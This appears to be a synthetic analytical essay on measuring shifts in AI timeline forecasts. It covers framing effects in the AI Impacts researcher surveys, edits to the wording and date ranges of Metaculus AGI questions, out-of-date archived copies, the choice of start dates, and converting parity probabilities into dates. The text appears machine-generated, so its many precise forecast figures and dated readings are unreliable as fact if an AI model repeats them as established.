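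A later forecast in 2023 than in 2016 does not show that researchers had grown more pessimistic about AI if the date forecast in 2016 had already passed. In the 2016 results that AI Impacts published, the median respondent with the fixed-probabilities framing gave AI a 50 percent chance of winning the World Series of Poker within 3 years, by 2019, and of beating the best players at new levels of Angry Birds within 4 years, by 2020. The survey team kept every task in the questionnaire whether or not it thought AI had already managed it, and respondents in 2023 gave a number of years from 2023. Their forecasts for these two tasks therefore had to be later than the 2016 ones, however impressed they were by recent progress. HLMI and FAOL do not have this problem, because their forecast dates were still decades away.

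### Comparing answers within one framing

In 2023, respondents given the fixed-probabilities framing collectively expected a 50 percent chance of HLMI by 2040, 17 years later. Those given the fixed-years framing expected the same chance by 2057, 34 years later. The survey assigned the framings at random, so the gap comes from the answer format.

That 17-year difference is almost as large as the 19-year shift between 2016 and 2024. An analyst who compared the fixed-years answers from one round with the fixed-probabilities answers from the next could report a large change in expert opinion when there had been none.

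The question's framing already affected forecasts in 2016. When AI Impacts asked how many years it would take to reach a 50 percent chance of HLMI, the median answer was 40. When it asked other respondents for the chance of HLMI within 40 years, the median answer was 30 percent. The gap was larger for the job of AI researcher. The median respondent gave full automation a 50 percent chance within 50 years when asked for years, but only a 10 percent chance over the same period when asked for a probability. For a few individual tasks, asking for probabilities produced earlier forecasts than asking for years. The median forecast for speech transcription was a 50 percent chance within 10 years when respondents were asked for years, and a 65 percent chance within 10 years when they were asked for a probability.

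Separate HLMI results are patchy:

| Round | Fixed probabilities | Fixed years | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 50% after 40 years (median answer) | 30% within 40 years (median answer) | 50% after 45 years |
| 2022 | Not given separately | Not given separately | 50% after 37 years |
| 2023 | 50% after 17 years | 50% after 34 years | 50% after 24 years |
| December 2024 | Not reported | Not reported | 50% after 18 years |

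Yuen's test shows that forecasts shifted between 2022 and 2023 in the fixed-probabilities framing, since it used only those answers. The evidence for the fixed-years framing is indirect. Grace and colleagues note that its 2023 forecast of 34 years was shorter than the 2022 forecast of 37 years, which combined both framings. They also found that the fixed-years framing produced later dates in 2022, as it always had, so its forecast that year must have been more than 37 years. The wait in this framing therefore fell by at least 3 years, of which a little over one is the time between the surveys, and the true drop could be much bigger. The shift appears in both framings, but only the fixed-probabilities answers show that it was large.

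Comparing 2016 with 2023 within each framing suggests a shift toward earlier dates in both. In the fixed-probabilities framing, the 50 percent date moved from about 2056 to 2040. In the fixed-years framing, respondents in 2016 gave HLMI a 30 percent chance by 2056, while those in 2023 gave it a 50 percent chance by 2057. Neither comparison is strict, because the 2016 figures are median answers and the 2023 figures come from averaged curves. The two methods can produce different results from the same set of answers, as they did for Ines, Tomas and Ruth. Putting an exact number on either shift would require a fresh calculation from the 2016 data.

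Only the combined date is available for 2024. In 2023, the fixed-probabilities answers alone gave a date 7 years earlier than the combined one, so a large enough change in the mix of framings could in principle account for all of the 5-year shift between the 2023 and 2024 surveys. Nothing suggests that AI Impacts changed the mix, but separate 2024 results for each framing would be the simplest way to confirm the shift.

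## Checking the wording of the long-running Metaculus questions

A survey has a separate questionnaire for each round, but a Metaculus question has a single page. When administrators edit the question, it keeps its number, comments and chart. The chart joins forecasts from before and after the edit in one continuous line, with only the latest text beside it. The continuous line is therefore not evidence that forecasters were answering the same question throughout.

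Metaculus has edited both of the long-running questions that ask for a date. It renamed the weakly general AI question and later removed its limit on training data. It changed the tests in the general AI question some time after that question opened, and also dropped a minimum score and shortened the range of dates. There is no sign that the parity question was edited, though the evidence is limited.

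### How to compare dated copies

Checking the wording requires copies of each question's page from different dates. Web archives hold some, and other sites reproduce the text. Our World in Data, a statistics site, republished one of the questions. Users of Manifold, a site where people bet play money on predictions, have copied two into their own markets. Longterm Wiki, an online reference work on AI risk, saves copies of the pages it cites.

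Checking the wording involves recording each copy's title, resolution criteria, closing date and the range of dates forecasters can choose from, then searching the moderators' notes and comments for mentions of an edit. A missing note is only weak evidence that the wording stayed the same. For example, Our World in Data's *Date Weakly General AI is Publicly Known* (2020) reproduces the weakly general AI question after Metaculus had renamed it, but its text doesn't mention the change.

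That copy is from March 2023, but it is dated 18 January 2020, the day the question opened. Anyone who took the printed date for the date of the copy would wrongly conclude that the question had been about "weakly general AI" from its first day.

Many copies have no date, but the page usually contains clues. The text can't be older than the papers it cites or the archived copies of web pages it links to. News stories in the margin also help, as does the page layout, which Metaculus has redesigned several times.

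A higher number of forecasters probably means a later copy, but it is a poor guide to how much later. The parity question had 1,386 forecasters in autumn 2024, after almost eight years, and about 2,800 some fourteen months later. Comments rose only from 147 to 188 over the same period, so the site may have changed how it counts forecasters.

These clues place an edit between the last copy with the old text and the first copy with the new text, but they rarely show the exact day.

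### The weakly general AI question

The oldest version is in Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised, tested*, an undated copy in an old page layout. It refers readers to the parity question as a related attempt to pin down AGI but doesn't mention the general AI question, which suggests that the text was written before that question opened in August 2020.

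A comparison with the March 2023 copy turns up four differences:

- The title is about the first "weakly general AI system" instead of the first "Artificial General Intelligence system".
- The criteria define "AI system" where they used to define "an artificial general intelligence".
- The title ends with "publicly announced" instead of "publicly known of".
- The passage on the difficulty of defining AGI has gone, along with a remark by the question's author, Anthony, that these tests set a somewhat lower bar than the parity question.

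Everything that decides the outcome is the same in both copies. Both list the same four tests, word for word: the Turing test, the Winograd schemas, SAT mathematics and Montezuma's Revenge. Both also require a "unified" system, meaning one that could, for instance, explain its reasoning on an SAT problem or describe its progress in Montezuma's Revenge. This rule is meant to exclude a bundle of separate programs, each built for one test.

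The procedure for settling the question didn't change either. Developers can demonstrate a system that passes or credibly state that they have one. If people dispute the claim, Anthony and two AI experts he chooses vote on it. The date that counts is the day somebody first describes the system publicly, so changing "known of" to "announced" in the title makes no difference.

Metaculus had renamed the question by 19 April 2022, when the New Savanna blog post *Is the world coming to an end in 2033?* quoted the new name. The renaming therefore happened sometime in the 27 months from January 2020. An obvious reason would be that a harder question about general AI opened in August 2020, but that is a guess.

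The name people used for the question doesn't help much in narrowing this down. A forum post, *6 year decrease of metaculus agi prediction*, still called it "AGI", and one of the comments mentions PaLM, a language model that Google announced in April 2022. The post's author may have seen the old title or been used to it. Another commenter warned that AI had already almost solved the four tasks, and that solving them would fall far short of automating all human work.

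The new title did not change the question's difficulty. The Decoder, an AI news site, compared the question's July 2023 forecast with one from early 2020. The title changed between those dates, but the tests probably stayed the same, so the comparison was fair with respect to wording.

The change to the SAT test is more serious. In the March 2023 copy, developers may train the system on fewer than ten SAT exams, plus any other mathematics problems arguably distinct from the SAT. The limit is missing from a copy saved in February 2026. People debating the question online were still quoting the limit in about 2024, so Metaculus probably removed it after that.

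This edit made the question easier. Companies train language models on web text that probably includes far more than ten SAT exams, and they seldom publish a list of that text. Under the old wording, a model with a perfect SAT score might not have counted, or nobody outside the company could have checked whether it did.

A single system has to pass all four tests, so the forecast date depends on the last test it passes. How far the edit should move a forecast therefore depends on the other three tests. Suppose a forecaster expects AI to pass the Winograd test in 2023, Montezuma's Revenge in 2027 and the Turing test in 2029. She expects it to pass the SAT test in 2024, or in 2031 if developers have to keep SAT exams out of the training data. Removing that limit moves her forecast from 2031 to 2029, although her opinion of AI is the same. If she had expected a system to pass the SAT test under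 the limit by 2028, removing the limit would not have changed her forecast.

The removal can therefore only make a careful forecaster's date earlier or leave it unchanged. A comparison of forecasts from before and after the edit may overstate how far opinions moved.

### The general AI question

The fullest text of this question is in an undated copy, Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested*. It too requires one unified system, which has to pass four tests:

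- A Turing test that lasts two hours, in which people can exchange text, images and audio. The judges have instructions to ask difficult questions and try to expose the machine. One pass is enough if Metaculus administrators consider the test well designed.
- A robotics test. Given a suitable robot body and written instructions, the system has to assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4, or something equivalent, on its own.
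- A knowledge test, using a set of questions that the researcher Dan Hendrycks and colleagues compiled across 57 subjects. The system has to average at least 90 percent overall and score at least 75 percent in every subject.
- A programming test. The system has to solve at least 90 percent of the interview-level problems in APPS, a collection of coding exercises, with a single attempt at each.

This question is meant to set a higher standard than the weakly general one. Its tests need only be possible for "at least some humans", whereas an ordinary graduate should find all of the weakly general question's tests easy. The rules for settling this question also differ slightly, because a committee of its author and two experts can declare that a system qualifies even if nobody has disputed the matter.

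These tests can't all have been in the question when it opened on 23 August 2020. Hendrycks and colleagues published the knowledge questions in September 2020 and APPS in May 2021, and the robotics test specifies a "circa-2021" model. Metaculus must have changed the criteria at least once, and it can't have added the programming test before 2021. It is unclear what forecasters had to predict in the first months, so we can't tell whether the change made the question easier or harder. A forecast from late 2020 is an unreliable baseline for comparison with later ones, even though they appear on the same chart.

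The Metaculus question probably had its present tests by 2022. That year the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on catastrophic risks and asked when one AI system would pass four tests. Three closely resemble those in the Metaculus question: the two-hour Turing test, questions across many fields, and APPS problems at interview level. The organisers most likely borrowed them from Metaculus. The fourth, Montezuma's Revenge, is from the weakly general question.

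*What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, which Hadshar wrote with the institute, ranks the tournament question as harder than the weakly general question and easier than the general one. That seems right in practice, since the tournament question has no robotics test. But the ranking isn't strict, because a system that could build the car but couldn't learn to play Montezuma's Revenge would satisfy the general question and fail the tournament question.

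Metaculus later relaxed the knowledge test. Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus Question*, a copy saved on 26 February 2026, requires only the 90 percent average, without the earlier minimum of 75 percent in every subject. Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question*, saved on 15 March 2026, has the same text for the first three tests. Manifold's copy is undated, so Metaculus could have made the edit at any time between about 2021 and February 2026.

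This change also made the question easier. A system that averages 92 percent but scores only 70 percent in one subject fails the old test and passes the new one. In principle, a system could even pass the new test with zero in five subjects, since full marks in the other 52 would bring its average to 91 percent. The change probably has little practical effect on forecasts, because most systems seem likely to take longer to pass the robotics and Turing tests.

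The February 2026 copy also has a new link for the model car, which leads to an archived page from 9 January 2025. Metaculus therefore edited the criteria between that date and February 2026. The new link doesn't change the test, but Metaculus may have dropped the minimum score at the same time, and perhaps the SAT limit in the other question too.

Manifold's market is supposed to follow the Metaculus criteria but still displays the older version of them. Anyone who relied on it for the current wording would describe the knowledge test incorrectly.

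### What a shorter date range does to the median

Metaculus has also changed the dates that forecasters can choose from in the general AI question. An undated copy of Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested* (2020) has a closing date of 24 December 2199. Its layout matches that of the parity question's page in autumn 2024, so it is probably from around then. Later copies have a closing date in January 2080, and the scale in the February 2026 copy ends in 2079.

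The effect of such a change on the median depends on where forecasters can put the probability they gave to dates after the new end date. If they can still enter a chance of "later than 2080", the median need not move. Someone who sees a 30 percent chance of a later date enters 30 percent there, and the year by which they see a 50 percent chance stays the same.

If the new range allows no later answers, the whole forecast has to fit inside it. Suppose a forecaster gives a 35 percent chance by 2045, 50 percent by 2060 and 70 percent by 2080. If the range ends in 2080, each figure has to be divided by 0.7 so that the total is 100 percent. The 35 percent for 2045 becomes 50 percent, so the median moves from 2060 to 2045 even though neither the wording nor the forecaster's opinion has changed.

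In general, if F(t) is the original probability that the system arrives by year t, and u is the last year allowed, the new median m is the year for which

F(m) = F(u) / 2

The effect is much smaller when most of the probability lies in the near future. In the copy that closes in 2199, the community prediction is a 25 percent chance by October 2026, 50 percent by April 2030 and 75 percent by April 2038, with 1.7 percent beyond the end of the range. The share after 2080 must therefore be between 1.7 and 25 percent. If we treat the community prediction as a single curve and draw a straight line between the 25 and 50 percent points, a 10 percent share after 2080 would mean that the squeeze moves the median about eight months earlier. The maximum share of 25 percent would move it about 21 months earlier.

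The older version did accept answers beyond its last date, as the 1.7 percent shows. If Metaculus kept that option, the shorter scale didn't force forecasters to choose earlier dates. It could still influence their answers, just as the furthest year offered in a survey can.

A range change is easiest to detect by comparing the forecasts just before and just after it. A small jump is weak evidence of a range change. For example, the median moved seven months earlier between 26 February and 15 March 2026, with no visible change in the criteria or the scale.

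Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised, tested* (2020) allows dates from March 2020 to 2200, and the scale still ends in 2200 in a Longterm Wiki copy from 20 March 2026. The two questions once had almost the same end date, but their end dates are now 120 years apart, which could explain part of any change in the gap between their medians.

### The parity question

The parity question describes an examination instead of a list of benchmarks. Manifold's *Human-machine intelligence parity achieved before 2030* quotes the Metaculus text that sets up the examination.

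1. Three expert interviewers examine one machine and three humans. The humans are graduate students, one each in physics, mathematics and computer science, from one of the top 25 research universities. Somebody other than the interviewers chooses them.
2. Over two hours, the interviewers send all four the same questions electronically. They can use text, images, speech or other means, and they choose questions that should favour the humans.
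3. The students and the machine can all use the internet, but none of them can consult another person. The students can't consult the machine either, because the text assumes that it isn't available online.
4. A neutral third party marks the answers without knowing whose they are.

Manifold's quotation leaves out the pass mark, which matters because beating the best of three graduate students is harder than beating the middle one. To win, the machine would also need to do well in all three fields, while each student specializes in only one.

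The Manifold market's question differs from Metaculus's, so its probability doesn't belong in the same series. Its author moved the deadline from 2040 to 2030 and added a ban on using other AI systems during the exam, which isn't in the quoted Metaculus rules. If nobody holds a suitable exam, the market settles at the author's estimate of whether an existing system could pass.

The Metaculus question had the same title on Anthony's page in autumn 2024 and November 2025. A few linked questions shorten "before 2040" to "by 2040", but the scheduled resolution date of 1 January 2040 makes the deadline clear. Forecasting ends on 1 January 2035, according to the November 2025 page.

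The history of the parity question's examination is harder to check, because there is only one quotation of it, which is undated. The oldest copy of the weakly general question describes the parity question as a "particular adversarial test", which is consistent with the quotation. There is no sign that the examination was edited, but the general AI question looked equally stable until its tests turned out to have been added after the question was written. A changed date range can't affect the parity question, because forecasters give a probability for a fixed deadline.

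### Where the text can be treated as fixed

In the table, "confirmed" means that at least two copies have matching text, and "probable" means that indirect evidence supports a longer period.

| Question | Confirmed | Probable | Known changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakly general AI | All four tests, from a copy made before the retitling (by April 2022) to March 2023 | January 2020 to about 2024 | New title by April 2022, with no effect on difficulty. SAT limit gone by February 2026, which made the question easier. |
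| General AI | First three tests, 26 February to 15 March 2026 | All four tests, from about 2022 until Metaculus dropped the minimum score, at an unknown date | Tests changed after opening, effect unknown. Minimum score gone by February 2026, which made the question easier. End of the date range moved from 2199 to about 2080. |
| Parity | Title only, autumn 2024 to November 2025 | Examination, December 2016 to November 2025, from the absence of any sign of an edit | None |

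## Measuring the shift on the Metaculus questions

In late October 2026, the median forecast on the weakly general AI question was September 2027. That was about 5 years earlier than the forecast in late 2020 and about 20 years earlier than the one in October 2021, but 20 months later than the one in July 2023. Metaculus barely changed the question in that time, so the size and direction of the shift depend on the starting date.

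The forecast for the general AI question moved nine or ten years earlier between October 2022 and October 2026, but this result also depends on the starting date. The earliest recoverable forecast for the parity question is from October 2024, almost eight years after the question opened, which is too late to show a long-run shift.

### Putting stored pages in order

A copy of a Metaculus page usually shows only the median forecast for one day, so anyone building a series from copies needs a date for each reading. An archive can store a page later than the day of the forecast it shows, for instance if it received an old version from a cache.

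Five copies of the weakly general AI question show what can go wrong:

| Copy stored | Total forecasters | Median |
|---|---|---|
| 21 December 2024 | 1,554 | 11 December 2026 |
| February 2025 | 1,523 | 21 October 2027 |
| 18 July 2025 | 1,663 | 2 May 2027 |
| 31 August 2025 | 1,674 | 19 April 2027 |
| November 2025 | 1,516 | 12 November 2027 |

The total number of forecasters on an open question normally only rises. Anthony's pages from February and November 2025 both have fewer forecasters than the one from December 2024, so their forecasts must be older. The November page has the lowest count of all. In order of forecaster count, the median moved from late 2027 to December 2026 towards the end of 2024, and had reached spring 2027 by the following summer. In order of page date, the median appears to jump ten months later at the start of 2025 and then move most of the way back.

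The counts also roughly date the two old forecasts. The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* reports 747 forecasters in July 2023, so the question gained about 47 a month from then until December 2024. It gained about 16 a month over the next seven months. At those rates, the counts of 1,516 and 1,523 date from between three and ten weeks before 21 December 2024, in October or November.

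The general AI question also has a stale copy. The Metaculus page stored in November 2025 shows a median of 29 November 2031 and 1,421 forecasters, fewer than the 1,499 on a copy from February 2025. Its forecast is therefore at least nine months older than its storage date. Comparing forecaster counts would miss a forecast that was a week or two out of date, but that matters little for a shift of several years.

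### The weakly general AI question

The Decoder gives the value for early 2020. The next two values come from commenters on *6 year decrease of metaculus agi prediction*, who read them off the chart in April 2022. One put the low of 2032 in August 2020, and another gave 2032 for November. The October 2022 reading comes from Hadshar. *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10* (Leong, 2023) provides the March 2023 reading, describing the date as "a little over two years" away. The later readings come from Metaculus pages, except for the July 2023 value, which comes from The Decoder.

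| Date of forecast | Median | Change from then to October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2020 | 2050 | About 22 years earlier |
| August to November 2020 | 2032 | About 5 years earlier |
| October 2021 | 2047 | About 20 years earlier |
| 12 April 2022 | 2036 | About 9 years earlier |
| 31 October 2022 | 2028 | 4 to 16 months earlier |
| 24 March 2023 | About mid-2025 | About 2 years later |
| July 2023 | January 2026 | 20 months later |
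| Probably October or November 2024 | October or November 2027 | About 2 months earlier |
| 21 December 2024 | 11 December 2026 | 9 months later |
| 31 August 2025 | 19 April 2027 | Over 4 months later |
| 30 October 2025 | 17 October 2027 | 6 weeks earlier |
| 20 June 2026 | 23 June 2028 | Almost 10 months earlier |
| 26 October 2026 | 3 September 2027 | |

Almost all of the 20-year shift since October 2021 happened within a year. The median forecast fell from 2047 to 2028 by 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so ChatGPT can't have caused the drop. Every reading since then has been between mid-2025 and mid-2028.

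The opening months are the least reliable part of the series. Only about 20 people had made forecasts when the median stood at 2050, so a few newcomers could have moved it a long way. By April 2022, 354 people had made forecasts. Measuring from the first forecasts gives the largest shift in the table, but that starting point is based on the smallest group of forecasters.

In July 2023, The Decoder put the median at October 2042 "about a year ago", in the summer of 2022, which doesn't fit the other published values. The median would have had to rise by six years after April 2022 and then fall by about 14 years before the end of October. A simpler explanation is that The Decoder dated the figure loosely. *6 year decrease of metaculus agi prediction* describes 2036 as six years earlier than previous estimates, so the median was probably about 2042 shortly before that post.

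Another Metaculus question also suggests that 2042 is wrong for that summer. *As of July 1, 2022, when will top forecasters expect the first* (2020) asked people to predict what AGI date the site's top forecasters would give on that day. The answer was June 2030, about five years earlier than the 81 participants had expected. June 2030 doesn't belong in the table because it is the top forecasters' estimate rather than the whole community's.

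### Why a nearby date tends to move later

A median of January 2026 has to move later if no system has passed the tests by then, so some of the 20-month shift since July 2023 was unavoidable. That part of the shift shows that the earlier forecast was too early, but it doesn't show that forecasters have lowered their estimate of how fast AI is progressing.

Between July 2023 and October 2026, the median forecast date moved 20 months later. The time remaining until that date still fell by about 20 months, from 30 months to 10, because 39 months had passed.

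It is possible to estimate how far a date would drift from the passage of time alone. Let F(t) be the original probability that the system arrives by date t. If nothing has happened by date n, a forecaster with otherwise unchanged views should drop the probability before n and spread the rest in the same proportions. The new median m is then the date for which

F(m) = (1 + F(n)) / 2

In August 2025, the forecast on Anthony's question was a 25 percent chance that a system would qualify by 9 January 2026, 50 percent by 19 April 2027 and 75 percent by 5 June 2030. Linear interpolation between these points puts about 41 percent of the probability before 26 October 2026. A forecaster who started from that curve and learned only that no system had qualified by then would move the median to November 2029, when the original cumulative probability reached about 70 percent.

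The published median in October 2026 was two years earlier than that, but the comparison isn't quite fair. In Metaculus' figures for that month, 25 percent of the probability fell on dates up to 23 September 2026, which had already passed. Some forecasters may not have updated their forecasts. Others may think an existing system already qualifies and somebody will confirm it later, which would make a past date a sensible answer. Applying the same correction to the October 2026 curve gives a median of November 2028.

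Between August 2025 and October 2026, the forecast moved earlier by about a year on the corrected figures but later by more than four months on the published ones. The corrected dates are rough because they rely on straight lines, but the direction of the change depends on whether the analyst allows for the time that has passed.

### The general AI question

Metaculus changed this question's tests sometime after it opened, so the earliest useful readings are from 2022. The sources are the same as before. The copy from February 2025 is itself undated, so its forecast may be somewhat older.

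| Date of forecast | Median | Change from then to October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Probably early 2022 | Mid-2057 | About 27 years earlier |
| 31 October 2022 | 2040 | 9 to 10 years earlier |
| 24 March 2023 | About 2033 | About 2 years earlier |
| July 2023 | October 2031 | About a year earlier |
| Probably October or November 2024 | 31 July 2032 | 21 months earlier |
| By 22 February 2025 | 4 April 2030 | 7 months later |
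| 9 August 2025 | July 2032 | 20 months earlier |
| 30 October 2025 | June 2033 | 31 months earlier |
| 20 June 2026 | February 2033 | 27 months earlier |
| 26 October 2026 | 8 November 2030 | |

The Decoder's article dates the mid-2057 forecast to "a year ago", as it does its doubtful value for the other question. If both values came from the same part of the charts, the mid-2057 forecast is also from early 2022.

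Since October 2022, the median on the general AI question has moved nine or ten years earlier, while the weakly general median has hardly moved. Most of the difference arises because the weakly general median had already fallen to 2028 by then. That was at most about six years away, so it could not move nine years earlier. The general AI median was still 17 or 18 years away.

The two questions look more alike when compared by the time remaining until the forecast date. That time fell from five or six years to ten months on the weakly general question, and from 17 or 18 years to four on the general one. Both times fell by roughly four-fifths, though each would have fallen by four years even if the forecast date had not changed.

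The general AI median also made most of its move quickly. More than eight of the nine or ten years came in the first nine months, bringing the median to October 2031 by July 2023. From then until June 2026 it fluctuated between April 2030 and June 2033 with no clear direction. The June 2026 median was more than a year later than the July 2023 median.

The general AI median then moved 27 months earlier in four months, while the weakly general median moved almost ten months earlier. The simultaneous moves suggest that forecasters reacted to something, but the general AI median had been at April 2030 once before and didn't stay there. Another reading at the new level would be better evidence of a lasting shift than the size of the drop.

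The spread of the forecast also changed, which the median doesn't show. On Metaculus' page from August 2025, the middle half of the probability ran from November 2027 to December 2041, a span of 14 years. By October 2026 it ran from March 2028 to October 2036, less than nine years. The late end moved five years earlier and the early end four months later, so the forecasts became more concentrated around the early 2030s.

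The August 2025 copy still has the old date range, which ends in 2199, so Metaculus shortened the range after that copy was made. The October 2025 and June 2026 medians were both later than the August 2025 median. If the shorter range moved the median earlier, other changes more than offset that effect.

### Choosing the dates before looking at the values

Without misquoting anything, a writer can make the shift on the weakly general question look dramatic by starting in October 2021, the median's highest point after the first few months, or small by starting in late 2022. The simplest protection is to report the whole series, or at least its turning points, which fit in one sentence. The median fell from 2050 to 2032 during 2020, rose to 2047 by October 2021, fell to 2028 within a year, and has since stayed between 2025 and 2028.

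Fitting a trend line doesn't avoid the problem, because the line also needs a start date. In the discussion under *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10*, a contributor fitted a straight line to the whole history of the general AI question up to early 2023. On that line, the forecast date moved 5.5 years earlier per calendar year. Extending the line until the forecast date met the current date gave an arrival date of 9 October 2025.

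Using only the forecasts from 2022 onwards nearly tripled the slope, to 16 years per year, and moved the projected arrival date almost two years earlier, to 31 October 2023. Both projected dates have passed, and in October 2025 the community's median forecast was June 2033.

The two lines differ so much because of the shape of the data. One participant saw an upside-down V, with forecast dates drifting later through 2021 and then falling steeply. Another saw a single steep drop in early 2022 and little movement after it. A straight line fits neither description. Even downloading the data again changed the slope of the first line from 6.5 to 5.5 years and its arrival date by four months.

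The other protection is to fix the dates by a rule that doesn't depend on the values. One possible rule is to take a reading every October:

| October of | Weakly general AI | General AI |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2047 | No reading |
| 2022 | 2028 | 2040 |
| 2023 | No reading | No reading |
| 2024 (estimated date) | October 2027 | July 2032 |
| 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 |
| 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 |

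The rule leaves out July 2023 and December 2024, when the weakly general median was unusually early, and June 2026, when it was unusually late. In the October readings for this question, the forecast had one very large fall and then moved by at most 16 months over four years. On the general AI question, the fall came later and was less complete.

A rule for choosing the start date should also account for how few people may have forecast by then. On the weakly general question, starting when the question opened means using the forecast of about 20 people. Requiring at least, say, 100 forecasters would prevent that, provided the analyst sets the minimum before seeing which date it picks.

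To compare Metaculus with the researchers, one could instead use the dates of the AI Impacts surveys. The Metaculus readings closest to the last two rounds are from July 2023 and December 2024. Between those readings, the weakly general median shifted to a date 11 months later. The researchers' forecast for high-level machine intelligence shifted to a date 5 years earlier between the two rounds. That contrast might disappear with a Metaculus reading from October 2023, the month of the survey, because the median has moved by most of a year within a few months.

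### The parity question

The median forecast on Anthony's parity question was 97.5 percent in October 2024. It was 96 percent in September 2025, according to a panel of related questions beside Metaculus' *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (2020), and Anthony's page also shows 96 percent in November 2025. No values from before October 2024 are recoverable, including any from 2021 and 2022, when the median on the weakly general AI question moved most.

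Near 100 percent, a change in odds (the probability of success divided by the probability of failure) is more informative than a change in percentage points. Manifold's *Will AI progress surprise Metaculus?* reproduces a Metaculus question that treats a tripling of the parity question's odds within two months as a sign of sudden progress. Tripling the odds raises a 60 percent probability to 81.8 percent but a 90 percent probability to only 96.4 percent. Between October 2024 and November 2025, the probability fell by 1.5 percentage points, while the odds fell by more than a third, from 39:1 to 24:1.

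To turn the probability into a date, an analyst has to assume how the chance is spread over the years. The simplest assumption is a constant yearly rate h. The chance that nothing has happened after T years is then e^(−hT). If p is the chance that it *has* happened, 1 − p = e^(−hT), and so

h = −ln(1 − p) / T

In November 2025, p was 0.96 and about 14.1 years were left until January 2040. The natural logarithm of 1 − p, or 0.04, is −3.22, and dividing 3.22 by 14.1 gives a yearly rate h of about 0.23. At this rate, the chance of parity in any one year is about 20 percent if parity hasn't already happened. The cumulative chance reaches 50 percent after ln(2)/h years, or about three years.

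| Forecast | p | T | h | Implied 50% date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024, median | 97.5% | 15.2 | 0.24 | August 2027 |
| October 2024, mean | 83.2% | 15.2 | 0.12 | September 2030 |
| November 2025, median | 96% | 14.1 | 0.23 | December 2028 |

The rate accounts for the approaching deadline. At an unchanged rate, the probability would have fallen from 97.5 to 96.7 percent between the two dates because fewer years were left. This explains about half of the observed drop without any change of opinion, though the true share could be larger or smaller because Metaculus displays the later value as a whole number.

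The mean in October 2024 was far below the median because a minority of forecasters gave much lower answers. It implies a 50 percent date three years later.

The constant rate is assumed for convenience, and few forecasters would defend it. It makes parity as likely in the next twelve months as it would be in 2037 if it hadn't come before then. People who expect AI to keep improving would start with a low rate and let it rise. If the rate starts at zero in November 2025 and rises linearly, and the chance by 2040 is still 96 percent, the 50 percent date is T × √(ln 2 / 3.22), or about 6.5 years away, in June 2032. Changing the assumption about the rate moves the date by three and a half years, much more than the difference between the two medians in the table.

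Values near 100 percent make this worse. One forecaster might be almost sure that a machine will pass in 2028, and another that it will pass in 2034. If both leave 4 percent for the chance that nobody ever organises the exam or that a war stops research, both will answer 96 percent, although their expected dates are six years apart. If either later moved their expected date by several years, their answer might not change.

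A question with a nearer deadline would distinguish between the two assumed rates. Manifold's play-money market on a similar exam before 2030 stood at 74 percent, while a constant rate of 0.23 from November 2025 would give 61 percent. But the market price is undated. It implies the same rate of 0.23 if it comes from early 2024, and 0.33 if it comes from November 2025. The market also has different participants and somewhat different rules, so we can't use it to tell which assumed rate is closer to what Metaculus forecasters believe.

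## How the answer changes when differently worded questions are mixed

Comparing the 2016 researcher survey's forecast for full automation of labor (FAOL) with the 2024 survey's forecast for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) makes human-level AI seem to have come 96 years closer. Comparing the 2016 HLMI forecast with the 2024 FAOL forecast makes it seem to have moved 37 years further away. Both comparisons quote the forecast years correctly but mix two different questions. Compared with the same question in 2016, the 2024 forecast was 19 years earlier for HLMI and 40 years earlier for FAOL.

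### Splitting a mixed shift into two parts

Suppose one forecast answers question A at an early date and another answers question B at a later date. Write A₁ and B₁ for the years that people forecast at the early date, and A₂ and B₂ for the years they forecast at the later one. The apparent shift is

B₂ − A₁ = (B₂ − B₁) + (B₁ − A₁)

The first bracket is B's own shift, and the second is the gap between the two questions at the early date. From FAOL in 2016 to HLMI in 2024, HLMI's own shift is −19 years and the gap is 2061 − 2138 = −77 years, for a total of −96 years. From HLMI in 2016 to FAOL in 2024, FAOL's own shift is −40 years and the gap is +77 years, for a total of +37 years.

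It is equally valid to use A's own shift and the gap at the later date:

B₂ − A₁ = (A₂ − A₁) + (B₂ − A₂)

For the first example, that gives −40 − 56 = −96. The total is the same, but the change of question now accounts for 56 years instead of 77, because the gap shrank between the surveys.

People who mix questions can seldom do either calculation. They often switch questions because nobody asked the new one at the early date or nobody repeated the old one later, so they don't know how much the answers to the two differ.

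### One name for three milestones

In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Müller and Bostrom report a survey they ran in 2012 and 2013. They coined the name "high-level machine intelligence" because existing terms such as "artificial general intelligence" might have associated the questionnaire with one camp. They invited 549 people, of whom 170 answered. The invitees were participants in a conference on the philosophy of AI, participants in two conferences on AGI, members of the Greek AI association, and the 100 most-cited AI authors.

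AI Impacts kept the name in 2016 but raised the bar:

| | Müller and Bostrom | AI Impacts |
|---|---|---|
| What machines must do | Most human professions | Every task |
| How well | At least as well as a typical human | Better than human workers |
| Cost | Not mentioned | Cheaper than human workers |

A machine that did most jobs as well as an average worker, at ten times the wage, would meet the first definition but not the second. The first is also vaguer; Müller and Bostrom later wrote that it might have been better to specify "most", which could mean most professions on a list or the professions that most people work in.

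The figure usually cited from their survey is 2040, the overall median year for a 50 percent chance. Compared with 2042 in the 2024 AI Impacts survey, it suggests that expectations have barely changed in twelve years, and if anything have moved slightly later.

The starting year is also a choice, because the paper's abstract gives the result as a range, 2040 to 2050. The AGI conferences supplied 72 of the 170 answers, with a median of 2040, while the other three groups had medians of 2048, 2050 and 2050. Starting from 2050 instead of 2040 would turn the two-year delay into an eight-year advance.

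The 2016 AI Impacts results make it possible to see where the missing shift went. Müller and Bostrom asked for the years that matched set probabilities and reported the median answer. When AI Impacts asked in the same format, the median answer was 2057. The path from 2040 to 2042 therefore has three steps:

1. From 2040 to 2057, 17 years later. The definition and the respondents changed, and some opinions may have changed too.
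2. From 2057 to 2061, 4 years later. The statistic changed from the median answer in one format to the aggregate forecast, which combines both formats.
3. From 2061 to 2042, 19 years earlier. Only this step compares the AI Impacts question with itself.

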